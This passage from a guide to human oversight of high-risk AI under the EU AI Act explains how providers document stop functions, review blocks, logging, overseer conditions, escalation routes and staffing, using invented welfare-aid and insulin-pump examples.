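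An entry for a stop function therefore needs two more rows, one describing the state after the halt and one explaining why that state is safe. The figures below are invented, and a real provider would need clinical evidence for its own.

| Question | Entry for "Stop" |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The doctor or patient presses "Stop"; the system also stops after 15 minutes without a valid blood reading |
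| What the overseer sees | The time of the halt, the last valid reading and how much of the current dose the patient has received |
| Possible action | The doctor prescribes doses without the software; the patient follows the written plan |
| Speed | Proposals end within one second and the pump stops within three |
| State after the halt | The pump delivers nothing, and the system cancels every dose that the patient has not yet received; the patient injects insulin by hand according to the doctor's plan |
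| Why that state is safe | The software can no longer affect the dose, and the written plan replaces the missing insulin; without the plan, the state is safe for two hours at most, so the pump sounds a reminder after one |
| Failure | If the pump has no connection, the doctor's command does not reach it, and the patient has to press the button on the pump |
| Version | Software 2.1 with pump firmware 5.0 or later |
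| Test | Testers stopped 50 pumps at different points in a dose, 10 of them without a connection; a signed report gives the amount delivered after each command |

The two additional rows also show that the product cannot make the state safe by itself. A doctor must have written the plan, and the patient must have insulin and a syringe or pen at home. These are organisational measures, and the entry should refer to them.

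The draft standard's subclause 5.7.5 is headed "Safe state transition". A halt takes time and can go wrong partway through, so the provider should describe the transition as well as the restart. For example, after an hour's halt, the pump system should not offer the doctor a dose based on blood values taken before the halt.

Stopping a system can also cause harm in an office. If an official stops the aid software on the evening before payment day, 400 families may receive nothing. The safe state might be to pay each family last month's amount, but new applicants didn't receive a payment last month, so the entry would have to cover them separately.

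### Holding back unreviewed outputs

A software block withholds an output until somebody has reviewed it. The draft standard covers such blocks in its clause on remote biometric identification, where subclause 5.8.1 addresses the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". This fits the rule in Article 14(5) that two people must confirm a match. Providers of other systems can also use software blocks, such as the aid software's mandatory review screen.

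The entry has to define what the software accepts as a review, such as opening the file, clicking a button or giving a reason. It should also describe what happens if nobody completes one. A block that releases the output after 48 hours only delays it, and an overworked office may come to depend on the automatic release without noticing.

Blocks also fail when the output reaches people by another route. A camera system might withhold a match on the main screen but include the person's name in an email announcing a case for review. An administrator might be able to export the whole list, or confirm a hundred cases with one click. In a good test, testers therefore try every route to an unreviewed output, including exports, messages and connections to other software, and the entry lists the routes they tried.

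When two people have to confirm a result, the second can easily follow the first. Subclause 5.8.3 of the draft covers mechanisms for reviewers' independence. One possible mechanism is to hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has entered their own. Testers can then check the entry by seeing whether any screen or message reveals the first decision before then.

### Logs

Logs are records that the system makes automatically while it runs. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor how it operates when a deployer uses it. That general list does not expressly include the overseer's decision, but AESIA wants the system to record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did.

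Anyone assessing oversight needs to see both the software's proposal and the official's final decision. If the log shows only that the office paid €480, nobody can tell whether the official corrected the software or agreed with it, and if it shows only the proposal of €420, nobody can tell what the family received. A useful record would also include when the official opened the case, when they decided, their reason, and the software version. The EDPS wants deployers to record and analyse all overrides, and to check a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, covering different outcomes. The provider's entry should therefore explain how to find overrides in the log and how to draw such a sample.

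Two draft standards deal with logging in more detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side. Its consultation draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), gave a user's override as an example of an event to record and listed human oversight among the triggers for logging. It also required the technical documentation to specify how logging interacts with the people who control the system, and to justify the precision of the timestamps. Precision to the minute is enough for the aid office, but for the pump it would not show whether the doctor pressed "Stop" before or after the dose began.

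The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and connects it to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour that avoids parallel work. Readers looking for the oversight standard may need to check the number, because the topic now has its own part. In *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German electrical engineering association VDE still expected EN 18229-1 to cover human oversight as late as February 2026.

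The European draft that CEN submitted to its members for comment counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. An unanswered alert or a review that never takes place can therefore be an event. This is valuable because a log of clicks alone does not show what overseers failed to do.

The draft also explains that, for a system's functioning to be traceable, an authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This would be difficult if a log omitted the version number, and nobody could match an incident to the right entry in the documentation.

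How much a provider must log depends on the danger. If the harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it to a cause. For the insulin pump, that could take years, because damage from slightly wrong doses may not appear sooner. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log. The contents list published by DIN includes a subclause on events that help the deployer monitor the system and, for biometric identification, another on the people involved in the review.

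Like the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1 has no legal effect yet. It went out for comment in May 2026. Publication is planned for May 2027, and the text may still change.

Logging can fail too, for example when the memory is full, and the international draft requires the provider to specify what happens when it does. The system can stop or carry on without a record. The aid software should probably stop, since most payments can wait a few hours while a technician frees space. For the pump, it is probably safer to continue and alert the clinic, because a patient who needs insulin cannot wait for a technician.

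## How should organisational arrangements be described?

A provider has to describe organisational measures for workplaces that it doesn't run and may never see, whereas it can test a technical measure such as an override button on its own premises. Two provisions of the EU AI Act seem to conflict here. Article 14(3)(b) has the provider identify measures for the deployer to implement, while Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities.

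The conflict is smaller than it looks. Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) gives the deployer this freedom "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures", so the deployer can decide how to carry out a measure but not whether to. If the instructions for the aid software require an official to read a family's papers before approving an amount, the office can choose the official, the room and the hours, but an official must still read the papers.

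### Conditions instead of organisation charts

The provider can respect both articles by writing conditions. A condition states what has to be true while the system is in use and leaves the deployer to bring it about. "The head of the benefits unit supervises two officials" instead describes a particular organisational structure, which might suit one office but make no sense in a town with no benefits unit.

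"Trained staff should supervise the system" avoids that mistake but is too vague to be useful. An office could satisfy it with one intern who has watched a video. A full entry gives the competence, the time and the longest delay, with a reason for each (the figures are invented):

| | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The official can work out an amount from the family's papers without the software, and has passed the exercise for the current version | Otherwise the official has nothing to compare the proposal with |
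| Minimum review time | 15 minutes per case, or 30 if the family's income is irregular | In the provider's trial, officials with 15 minutes caught 17 of 20 planted errors; officials with 5 minutes caught 8 |
| Longest delay before escalation | One working day after the official first doubts an amount | The software withholds the payment until somebody confirms it, and a late payment can cost the family its rent |
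| If the office cannot comply | It reviews new applications and irregular incomes first and provisionally pays other families last month's amount; after a month, it informs the provider and decides whether to suspend the software | Last month's amount has already had a full review, so it is safer than a hurried new one |

The reasons for a figure let an office judge whether that figure suits its own cases. They also let an authority see whether the provider based the 15 minutes on a trial or made the number up.

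The last row is the easiest to forget. Without it, an office that loses two officials in August must either halt everything or quietly ignore the condition, and it will probably ignore it. According to VDE's summary, Article 26(5) obliges the deployer to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. A smaller step, agreed in advance, may keep the office from having to suspend use.

A provider could abuse conditions by demanding an hour per case, knowing that no office will comply, and then blaming the office for every error. The reason column makes this harder, because the provider would have to show why its system needs an hour. The word "appropriate" in Article 14(3)(b) also makes it harder, since a measure that hardly any deployer can carry out is difficult to call appropriate.

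The draft standard prEN 18229-3 may eventually give more detail. In the table of contents from DIN, clause 5.4.1 is headed "Conditions for deployer-implemented measures and documentation". The heading could refer to conditions of this kind, or to the circumstances in which a provider may rely on the deployer at all.

### What three authorities advise

The EDPS, the Dutch data protection authority and AESIA give the most detailed official advice on these arrangements, each for a different purpose.

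The EDPS report of September 2025 sorts its recommendations into organisational measures, technical measures and the operator's profile, which covers expertise and intentions. Its organisational measures begin with stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours, which few providers would think of as oversight. The EDPS checklist of May 2026 turns the report into items that EU institutions can use to assess themselves, but the EDPS warns against using it as a formal test of compliance.

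The Dutch data protection authority groups its guidance under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), consists largely of questions for organisations to ask themselves. The final version of July 2025 keeps the four headings and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates.

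The Dutch guidance involves different legal stakes, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside that rule. If officials approve amounts without time to consider them, the office may therefore be making solely automated decisions without a legal basis.

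The Dutch tax authority uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention, and it reported human intervention for over three quarters of them. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) ("Explanation of the request to draw up a plan") that the tax authority still had to assess whether the intervention was meaningful. It asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. A deployer whose only evidence is that a person takes part can expect the same reply.

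The governance model in AESIA's guide 6 comes closest to the AI Act because the deployer adapts the provider's governance guides to its own structure and procedures. In the insulin pump example, the model includes people who understand the treatment, the technology and the risks to patients. Its procedures cover monitoring the patient's readings, handling alerts and validating doses.

All three authorities want training, written procedures and a real ability to reject an output, and they suggest testing people with deliberate errors. They differ most on workload, which the EDPS and the Dutch authority treat as central but AESIA's governance model doesn't list. An office that followed only AESIA's guide 6 could train its officials thoroughly and still give them too many cases to review properly.

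The sources also differ on who is responsible. AESIA says final responsibility for a prediction or decision inherently lies with the people who interact with the system. Under the Dutch draft, the organisation keeps ultimate responsibility, and the EDPS wants failures to lead to root-cause analysis rather than scapegoating. The Dutch and EDPS positions are more convincing, because the official using the system did not choose the software or the caseload. A provider should not treat the statement "the official bears final responsibility" in its instructions as an oversight measure.

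### The elements of an organisational entry

| Element | What the provider can specify | What evidence the deployer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The tasks that need a responsible person | Job descriptions; a dated list of names |
| Competence | What the overseer must be able to do | A competency matrix; results from test cases |
| Training | Content, exercises, pass mark, updates that require a repeat | Attendance; version of the material; individual results |
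| Authority | Decisions that the overseer can take without approval | A written delegation; overrides and what followed them |
| Time and workload | Minimum review time; tasks that nobody should combine | Cases per person per day; the share below the minimum time |
| Independence | Pressures and information to keep away from the overseer | Performance targets; each reviewer's separate decision |
| Escalation | Trigger, recipient's role, deadline, fallback | Each escalation, with the time of the answer |
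| Cover for absence | Roles that must never be vacant | Rotas with deputies; a record of gaps |
| Periodic review | The interval and the events that prompt a review | Minutes; changes made afterwards |

Although the provider can't name the overseer, it can list the overseer's tasks: reviewing amounts, answering officials' doubts, and deciding whether the office should keep using the software. AESIA calls the last of these "human in command", meaning that a person remains ultimately responsible for critical decisions. Under the EDPS checklist, the task description should state explicitly that the operator may override the system. An official can then cite that statement if a manager objects to an override.

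Competence requirements are better stated as abilities than as diplomas. Diplomas are easy to check, but a degree in social work doesn't show that someone can spot a wrong proposal. The Dutch draft includes questions about whether assessors could make the decision without the algorithm, know which factors it uses, and understand basic statistics.

Few people may have all of this at once. The Dutch draft acknowledges that judging an algorithm can be harder than making the decision itself, and it suggests a team that combines knowledge of the subject with knowledge of the system. It is therefore often better to write the condition as "The review includes somebody who can interpret the confidence interval" than to require every official to be able to do so. As evidence of competence, the EDPS checklist recommends a competency matrix for each role and periodic tests in which operators decide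 without the system. These tests also show whether operators are losing the skill to do work that the software now does.

**Training.** The provider can specify more about training than about any other element, because it knows how its system fails. The EDPS report recommends teaching operators how the system works, what it can't do, how to correct it and what their review is meant to achieve. It also recommends showing them real failures, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. The Dutch draft adds questions a trainee should be able to answer, such as how the output changes when one input changes, which groups the algorithm may flag more often, and how often it is wrong.

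Clause 5.6.2 of the draft standard covers training material, which proves little by itself. An attendance list shows only who attended. The results of a forced-error exercise are stronger evidence because they show who noticed the wrong amount. AESIA extends training to the patients who use the pump and calls for particular attention when there is a new release.

### Authority that people dare to use

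From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change a category but rarely did. According to the EDPS report, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade them. The Dutch draft adds that the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every correction. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

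On paper, these advisers had an override function, training and authority. To rule out such a case, a provider has to address the consequences of an override as well as the power to make one. For the aid software, it could write: "The official may change an amount without prior approval. A change made in good faith does not count against the official, even if it later proves wrong." The deployer can keep the written delegation and a record of what happened after each override.

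The Polish case is also a reason not to rely on logs alone. The Dutch draft says that monitoring can have a chilling effect, but also that the organisation should check the quality of people's decisions. If managers examine only overrides, officials are safest approving everything. The office can avoid this by checking a sample of both approvals and overrides, so that a careless approval is as likely to be criticised as a careless override.

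Targets can undermine overseers' authority even when nobody forbids them to use it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS report, many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that put volume before accuracy.

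A provider can set a condition on incentives, for example that the office doesn't assess overseers by the number of cases they approve or the money they save. Some deployers will see this as interference in personnel matters. That objection is reasonable if the provider prescribes a bonus scheme, but a condition that only rules out one harmful target leaves deployers free to choose any other.

Overseers also need some independence from the system's proposal. Both the EDPS report and the Dutch draft suggest that people record their own judgment before they see the system's output. This takes longer, so a provider might ask for it in one case out of twenty and have the office compare the person's judgment with the output. But more human discretion isn't always better. The Dutch draft points out that people have their own biases, and that an official who contacts a family for extra information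 may burden them.

### Time and workload

The Dutch draft states that no single amount of time is right for every decision. The EDPS report illustrates this with a photograph of a driver. Judging whether the photograph shows an offence takes longer than confirming that it shows somebody driving.

The provider should therefore set a minimum for each type of case and explain how it arrived at the figure. The Dutch draft recommends going through the process several times with the people who will do the work, using artificial data if necessary. The office can then use the minimum to work out how many officials it needs.

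An average review time is poor evidence that an office meets the minimum, because an official who spends 29 minutes on half of the cases and one minute on the rest still averages 15. The deployer should instead record the share of cases reviewed for less than the minimum. A one-minute review was almost certainly inadequate, but meeting the minimum doesn't prove that a review was adequate, because a case may be open for 20 minutes while the official mostly works in another window.

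The EDPS checklist has three further items that a provider can turn into conditions: a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and a break after especially serious or distressing decisions. Uber had one operator both watch the road and record events, which shows why the condition on other tasks is worth including.

### An escalation route

An escalation route needs a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and a fallback for when the recipient does not answer. For the aid software, the provider could write it like this:

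| Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official cannot settle whether an amount is right | A person with authority to decide individual cases | Answer within one working day | The deputy decides; if the deputy is also absent, the office pays the amount that the official worked out by hand and checks it later |
| Two officials disagree about an amount | A person who supervises neither of them in that case | Answer within one working day | The office pays the higher amount provisionally |
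| The same fault appears in three cases within a week | The person who can suspend the software for the whole office; the provider's support line receives a copy | Decision within two hours | Any official may stop the software |

The provider lists the roles, and the deployer adds names and telephone numbers. The office needs to enter the time of each question and answer in the evidence column of its own records. If nobody has used a route for a year, a test call is worthwhile, because either the software has worked very well or people have stopped reporting problems. If the office sends these questions by its own email, clause 5.4.3 of the draft standard is also relevant.

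The last fallback follows the EDPS checklist, under which operators should have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. A needless stop at ten in the morning does little damage in an office that pays once a day. If the system controlled a power grid, the provider would have to restrict this authority to people who understand what a halt would do.

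The checklist also recommends escalation when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. This could discourage disagreement, because an official with forty cases to finish has a good reason to agree with the system if every such disagreement goes to senior management. The official's decision should therefore stand while management reviews the case, unless waiting would do less harm.

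Neither the checklist nor AESIA's governance model has an item on cover for absence, although the whole route depends on it. The provider can list the roles that must always be filled while the system is running, and state what the system may still do if one becomes vacant. For the aid software, the office could keep collecting applications without an authorised reviewer but could not approve any amounts. A deputy has to meet the same conditions as the person they replace, because otherwise the office could have an untrained overseer when the usual one is on leave.

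### Two people for one identification

Article 14(5) requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification. It goes further than any other oversight provision in the Act because it sets a number of people. Both must be competent, trained and authorised, so a colleague who merely countersigns does not meet the requirement.

A control room can act on a match only when two qualified reviewers are on duty, so it needs a third to cover breaks and illness. The software can block unreviewed identifications, but the control room has to provide the reviewers. A provider could write: "If fewer than two qualified reviewers are on duty, the match remains unconfirmed and nobody acts on it."

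The Act doesn't define "separately". The EDPS report describes two ways for a pair of reviewers to work. In a sequential review, the second person checks the first person's decision. In a parallel review, each decides without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review fits "separately" better.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both confirm the same false match in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the second reviewer sees the first answer and copies it half the time, the figure rises to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%. If the second reviewer always copies, it is 10%, the same as with one reviewer. The true figure for a parallel review will be above 1%, because both reviewers are looking at the same blurred picture.

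The arrangements also need a rule for when the two reviewers disagree. The EDPS checklist recommends a documented tie-breaker, which is sensible for most decisions but risky here. If a third reviewer decides whenever the first two disagree, the office acts on a false match in 2.8% of cases instead of 1%. Article 14(5), read literally, might allow this, since two people would still have confirmed the match. But an office could then keep asking colleagues until it had two confirmations. It is safer to let one refusal block action until new evidence, such as a better picture, justifies a fresh review by two people, although the office will then also miss more genuine matches.

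Workplace hierarchy can also affect reviewers' independence. The Dutch draft notes that people in a strongly hierarchical organisation may not feel free to go against an algorithm, and they may feel even less free to contradict their manager. A provider can require that neither reviewer appraises the other's job performance. The draft standard has clauses on reviewers' independence (5.8.3) and competency (5.8.5), so more detailed requirements may follow.

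The exception to two-person review for policing, migration, border control and asylum depends on EU or national law, so a staff shortage alone doesn't allow a police force to use it. The provider should describe two-person review as the normal arrangement and ask any deployer that departs from it to record the legal provision it relies on. Article 26(2) still applies under the exception, so the single reviewer needs competence, training, authority and support.

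For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require a second person, but the EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings. An aid office might reasonably reserve this for refusals, because they can leave a family with nothing.

### Periodic review

Conditions go out of date and need review. The EDPS checklist calls for a review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, and clause 5.2.6 of the draft standard covers the "review of oversight assignments". For the aid software, the provider might specify a review every six months, after each new version, and whenever the caseload rises by a fifth.

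The reviewer should not be the manager whose targets are at stake. The EDPS checklist recommends an independent audit that includes the operators' roles. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that some respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested that an organisation's data protection officer could help supervise human intervention.

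Override rates are ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS report. That could mean the system was nearly always right or that the officers had stopped questioning it. Planted errors help to distinguish between these explanations, because the examiner knows the correct answer.

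The authorities disagree about where to test overseers with deliberate errors. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The Dutch draft recommends recurring "mystery shopping" with misleading data. The EDPS checklist calls for regular exercises wherever they don't harm the people affected or the operators' performance. The EDPS report gives airport security as a model. There, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught the threat.

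AESIA's caution is right for the insulin pump, where a missed error could reach a patient. For the aid software, the live method is probably better, because people are more attentive than usual when they know they are being tested. The provider could add fictional families to the ordinary queue and block every payment to them, so that no money is lost if an error is missed.

The results should also go back to the provider. One office that can't meet the 15-minute minimum has a staffing problem, but if most offices can't meet it, the provider can no longer claim that the measure is appropriate for deployers to implement. The provider then has to change the product or limit the uses for which it sells it.

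## When can one kind of measure stand in for the other?

If most offices cannot carry out a procedure, the provider may have to build a function that does the same job. The AI Act restricts replacing a function with a procedure, which is more tempting because writing instructions costs less than programming. On the most convincing reading, a procedure may replace a function only if the provider could not have built a function that would reduce the risk, and if people can do the job in the time they have. Functions can replace procedures more freely, but never completely, because Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversight however good the software is.

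### The order of preference

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's text of *Article 9* sets out three steps. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate. It also gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

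Suppose the aid software might wrongly refuse a family that qualifies for aid. The provider can remove part of this risk by preventing the software from proposing refusals, so that an official decides every possible refusal from the papers. Some families would still receive too little, so the provider adds a flag that sends doubtful amounts to a full review. The instructions then explain that the software tends to propose too little for families with irregular incomes, and officials practise on such cases.

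The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), on medical devices, has almost the same steps but requires manufacturers to apply them "in the following order of priority". Article 9(5) lacks those words, so a provider might argue that it can choose freely among the three. The argument is weak for design and control, because control measures are for risks that "cannot be eliminated", and a provider doesn't know which risks those are until it has tried to eliminate them. It is stronger for information, which Article 13 requires whatever the design has achieved. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard numbered prEN 18228, has a clause titled "Hierarchy of risk control", so the drafting committee evidently has an order in mind too.

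The device regulation is also stricter in requiring manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same phrase, but legislators later limited the duty to what is technically feasible. The device regulation also lists alarms among the protection measures, so an alarm takes priority over a warning in the manual or a training course. Both laws can apply to a product such as the insulin pump. Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets its maker combine the two risk-management procedures, and the maker should then follow the express order.

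The order starts with a design that leaves less to oversee. It does not place technical measures before organisational ones, because control measures, which come later, include both flags raised by the software and reviews carried out by an official. Article 14(2) fits this reading, because it directs human oversight particularly at residual risk.

After all three steps, the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The total matters because small risks add up. If six independent hazards each cause one family in 1,000 to receive a wrong amount, about six families in 1,000 will receive one. At 1,200 applications a day, that is about seven families a day. The draft prEN 18228 would require the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but CEN-CENELEC leaves the level to the provider.

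### What "when technically feasible" allows

The Act does not define "when technically feasible", the condition Article 14(3)(a) sets for built-in measures. The definition of "state of the art" in prEN 18228 is a useful guide, since the Act's preamble ties risk measures to the state of the art in AI. CEN-CENELEC defines the term as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology, which need not include research that is still experimental.

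On that basis, a warning for irregular incomes is feasible if comparable products have one, even if the provider's own engineers have never built such a warning. The provider probably does not yet have to use a method that has detected unreliable proposals only in a laboratory. Software cannot take account of a parent's job loss last week if the loss is not recorded in any register the software can access.

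Cost is harder to rely on. Articles 9(5)(a) and 14(3)(a) mention only technical feasibility, so being unable to afford a measure is not a reason under either. A provider could reply that Article 9(3) limits all of Article 9 to risks that it may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. But Article 9(3) determines which risks the provider has to manage, not how far it must reduce them. It also excludes few risks, because a risk is covered even if all the provider can do is put a useful warning in the manual.

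The law can hardly require every feasible function, whatever the cost. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risk, which leaves some room for judgement. A provider that rejects a feasible function because of its cost should therefore record cost as the reason and show that the remaining risk is acceptable without the function. If it calls the function infeasible instead, an assessor who has seen the function in a competitor's product will know that the claim is wrong.

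Article 14(3), in the European Commission's text, lets a provider use "either one or both" types of measure. For oversight alone, the provider may therefore choose a deployer-implemented measure even where a built-in one was possible. But Article 9(5)(a) still applies to the same risk. If a simple input check would catch an income with an extra zero, the provider cannot leave the error for officials to find. A procedure is a legitimate choice where a built-in function would not reduce the risk, as with a second pop-up window that everybody dismisses.

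A stop function has hardly any substitute. Article 14(4)(e) allows "a similar procedure" in place of a button, but that procedure must also leave the system in a safe state. Telling officials to phone the provider's support line would not be enough if the line closed at 5 p.m. and the software sent its payments to the bank at 6 p.m.

### How much a provider can leave to people

Subclause 5.2.4, on infeasible real-time intervention, is one of three headings in the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, that bear on substituting one kind of measure for the other. It concerns cases where people cannot do the job, the reverse of the situation in Article 14(3)(a), where the software cannot. A provider that can neither build a function nor give people enough time has no substitute available, so it has to change the design or narrow the intended purpose, for instance by excluding emergency payments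 that leave within seconds.

Subclause 5.2.5, "Overload and conflict", matters because a procedure that works for 100 cases may fail for 300. Workload is part of the measure, so a provider that relies on officials has to state how many cases it assumes they will handle.

Subclause 5.4.2, "Limitations on residual risk", appears under deployer-implemented measures in DIN's contents list. The heading suggests some limit on the risk that a provider may leave for the deployer's staff to catch. Such a limit would be sensible, since otherwise a provider could sell a poor system and prescribe an unrealistic amount of reviewing. Without waiting for the final text, a provider can write down, for each procedure, what would happen if nobody carried it out. The procedure may be enough by itself if a family would wait two days for €30, but it almost certainly isn't if a patient could die.

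Under Article 9(5), the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the context in which the system will probably be used. A benefits office, for example, is unlikely to employ a statistician. Under Recital 65, foreseeable misuse includes whatever may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It is easy to predict that an overworked official will approve cases without reading them. The provider should therefore treat unread approvals as a foreseeable misuse that it has to evaluate under Article 9(2)(b), rather than as a breach of the manual for which only the office is to blame.

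### Recording a function that could not be built

Under Recital 65, the provider should "document and explain the choices made" about risk measures. A recital isn't binding by itself, but Annex IV has a place for each part of the explanation. In this invented record, the aid software relies on last year's tax data because it has no access to a family's current income.

| What to record | Entry | Place in Annex IV |
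|---|---|---|
| The function considered | Automatic use of the family's current income | Point 2(e) |
| Why the provider could not build it | The tax office updates its register once a year, and no other register open to the software contains incomes; the provider last checked in September 2026 | Point 2(b) |
| The part it could build | The screen shows the date of the income data and highlights data older than six months | Point 3 |
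| The procedure that fills the gap | The official asks the family to confirm its present income before approving the amount | Point 3 |
| Evidence that people can do it | In a trial with 200 families, officials obtained an answer from 184 within three days | Point 2(g) |
| The remaining risk | The other 16 families (8%) provisionally receive last month's amount, and the office corrects it later; new applicants receive an emergency payment | Point 5 |
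| When to check again | Once a year, or as soon as a register with monthly incomes opens | Point 5 |

The row on the part the provider could build is there because a function is seldom infeasible in every respect. Here, the software can at least show that its data are old. Without the highlighted date, the official would have to remember to ask every family and would have no reason to ask any particular one.

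The last row is necessary because feasibility changes. Article 9(2) describes risk management as a continuous process with regular review, and an AI function that was experimental one year may be ordinary the next. A provider that keeps relying on the procedure after the obstacle is gone can no longer use that obstacle to justify it.

From this record, the instructions for use need only the procedure, the highlighted date and a sentence saying that the income data may be more than a year old. An official who knows the reason for the question is more likely to ask it, and to take particular care when a parent has just changed jobs.

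### A full example: proposing welfare aid

A regional agency uses the aid software for 1,200 applications a day, far more than the office in the earlier examples. The software proposes an amount for each family and flags some proposals for full review. An official also confirms each unflagged amount on a shorter screen, because AESIA thinks such a system needs a human in the loop. Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. Most of these families have children, so the record has to cover late payments as well as wrong ones.

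| Risk | Technical measure and its owner | Organisational measure and its owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is too low for a family with an irregular income | A flag that gives its reason (provider); the threshold for the flag (agency) | A 12-minute review against the family's papers (agency's head of review) | Share of wrong proposals that the software flags; share of reviews shorter than 12 minutes |
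| The income data are out of date | The date of the data on the screen (provider) | A question to the family about its present income (the official on the case) | Screen test; a monthly sample of files |
| The family wrongly receives nothing | The software cannot propose a refusal (provider) | Two officials decide each refusal (agency's head of review) | Attempts to produce a refusal in testing; refusals that the agency reverses on appeal |
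| Officials approve amounts without checking them | A forced-error mode (provider) | Exercises twice a year and further training (agency's training manager) | Planted errors that officials catch |
| Flagged cases pile up and payments are late | A counter of waiting cases and an alert at 200 (provider) | Enough reviewers, with rules on which cases go first (agency's director) | Daily flags, reviewers on duty, age of the oldest case |
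| One fault gives hundreds of families a wrong amount | A stop function that falls back on last month's amounts (provider) | A person with authority to stop the software, and a deputy (agency's director) | A timed test of the halt; a test call to both people |

The measures in each row relate to each other differently. In the row on refusals, the design spares people from looking for wrong refusals among the software's proposals, but people still make the decision. In the row on old data, oversight depends mostly on a procedure because the function doesn't exist. In the row on waiting cases, neither measure is much use alone, since the counter cannot review cases and the director cannot send for more reviewers without knowing that cases are piling up.

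The owner of an organisational measure should be a role with the power to carry it out. If the table listed the head of review as responsible for having enough reviewers, but only the director could hire, the measure would have no effective owner.

The provider can test the flag on 10,000 old cases overnight, but testing the 12-minute review requires a trial with people. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so the provider should write down before the trial what would count as success, for example that reviewers catch at least 65% of planted errors.

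### When an update breaks the staffing plan

All the figures that follow are invented. Version 3.4 of the software flags 15% of the 1,200 applications, or 180 a day. At 12 minutes each, the reviews take 2,160 minutes, which is 36 hours. A reviewer can do this work for about six hours a day, so the agency needs six reviewers. In general:

reviewers = applications × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ (60 × hours per reviewer)

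Now the provider releases version 3.5, which detects more kinds of doubtful case and flags 25% of applications. That makes 300 reviews and 60 hours of work.

| Situation | Flagged cases a day | Reviewers | Minutes available per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.4, full team | 180 | 6 | 12 |
| Version 3.4, two reviewers missing | 180 | 4 | 8 |
| Version 3.5, same team | 300 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Version 3.5, larger team | 300 | 10 | 12 |

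A technical change has stopped an organisational measure from working, although nobody at the agency has done anything differently. If the six reviewers keep spending 12 minutes on each case, 120 cases a day go unreviewed, and 600 families are waiting after a five-day week. If they review every case instead, they have 7.2 minutes for each.

A better flag can lead to fewer corrections if reviewers have to hurry. Suppose that 60 of the day's proposals are wrong. Version 3.4 flags 50 of them, and reviewers with 12 minutes notice 70% of the flagged errors, so they correct 35. Version 3.5 flags 56, but reviewers with 7.2 minutes notice only half, so they correct 28, and more families receive a wrong amount even though the software has improved. With ten reviewers, the agency would correct about 39 and would benefit from the update.

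Even six reviewers were too few for version 3.4, because 180 flagged cases a day is an average. If each application independently has a 15% chance of a flag, the standard deviation is √(1,200 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 12 cases. On roughly one day in forty, the software would flag more than 205 cases, and the agency would need a seventh reviewer. Real applications arrive in waves, for example after a factory closes, so the variation is probably larger.

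The calculation also leaves out the unflagged cases. At two minutes each, confirming 1,020 amounts takes another 34 hours a day under version 3.4, almost as long as the full reviews. An agency that staffed only for the flagged cases would have about half the people it needs.

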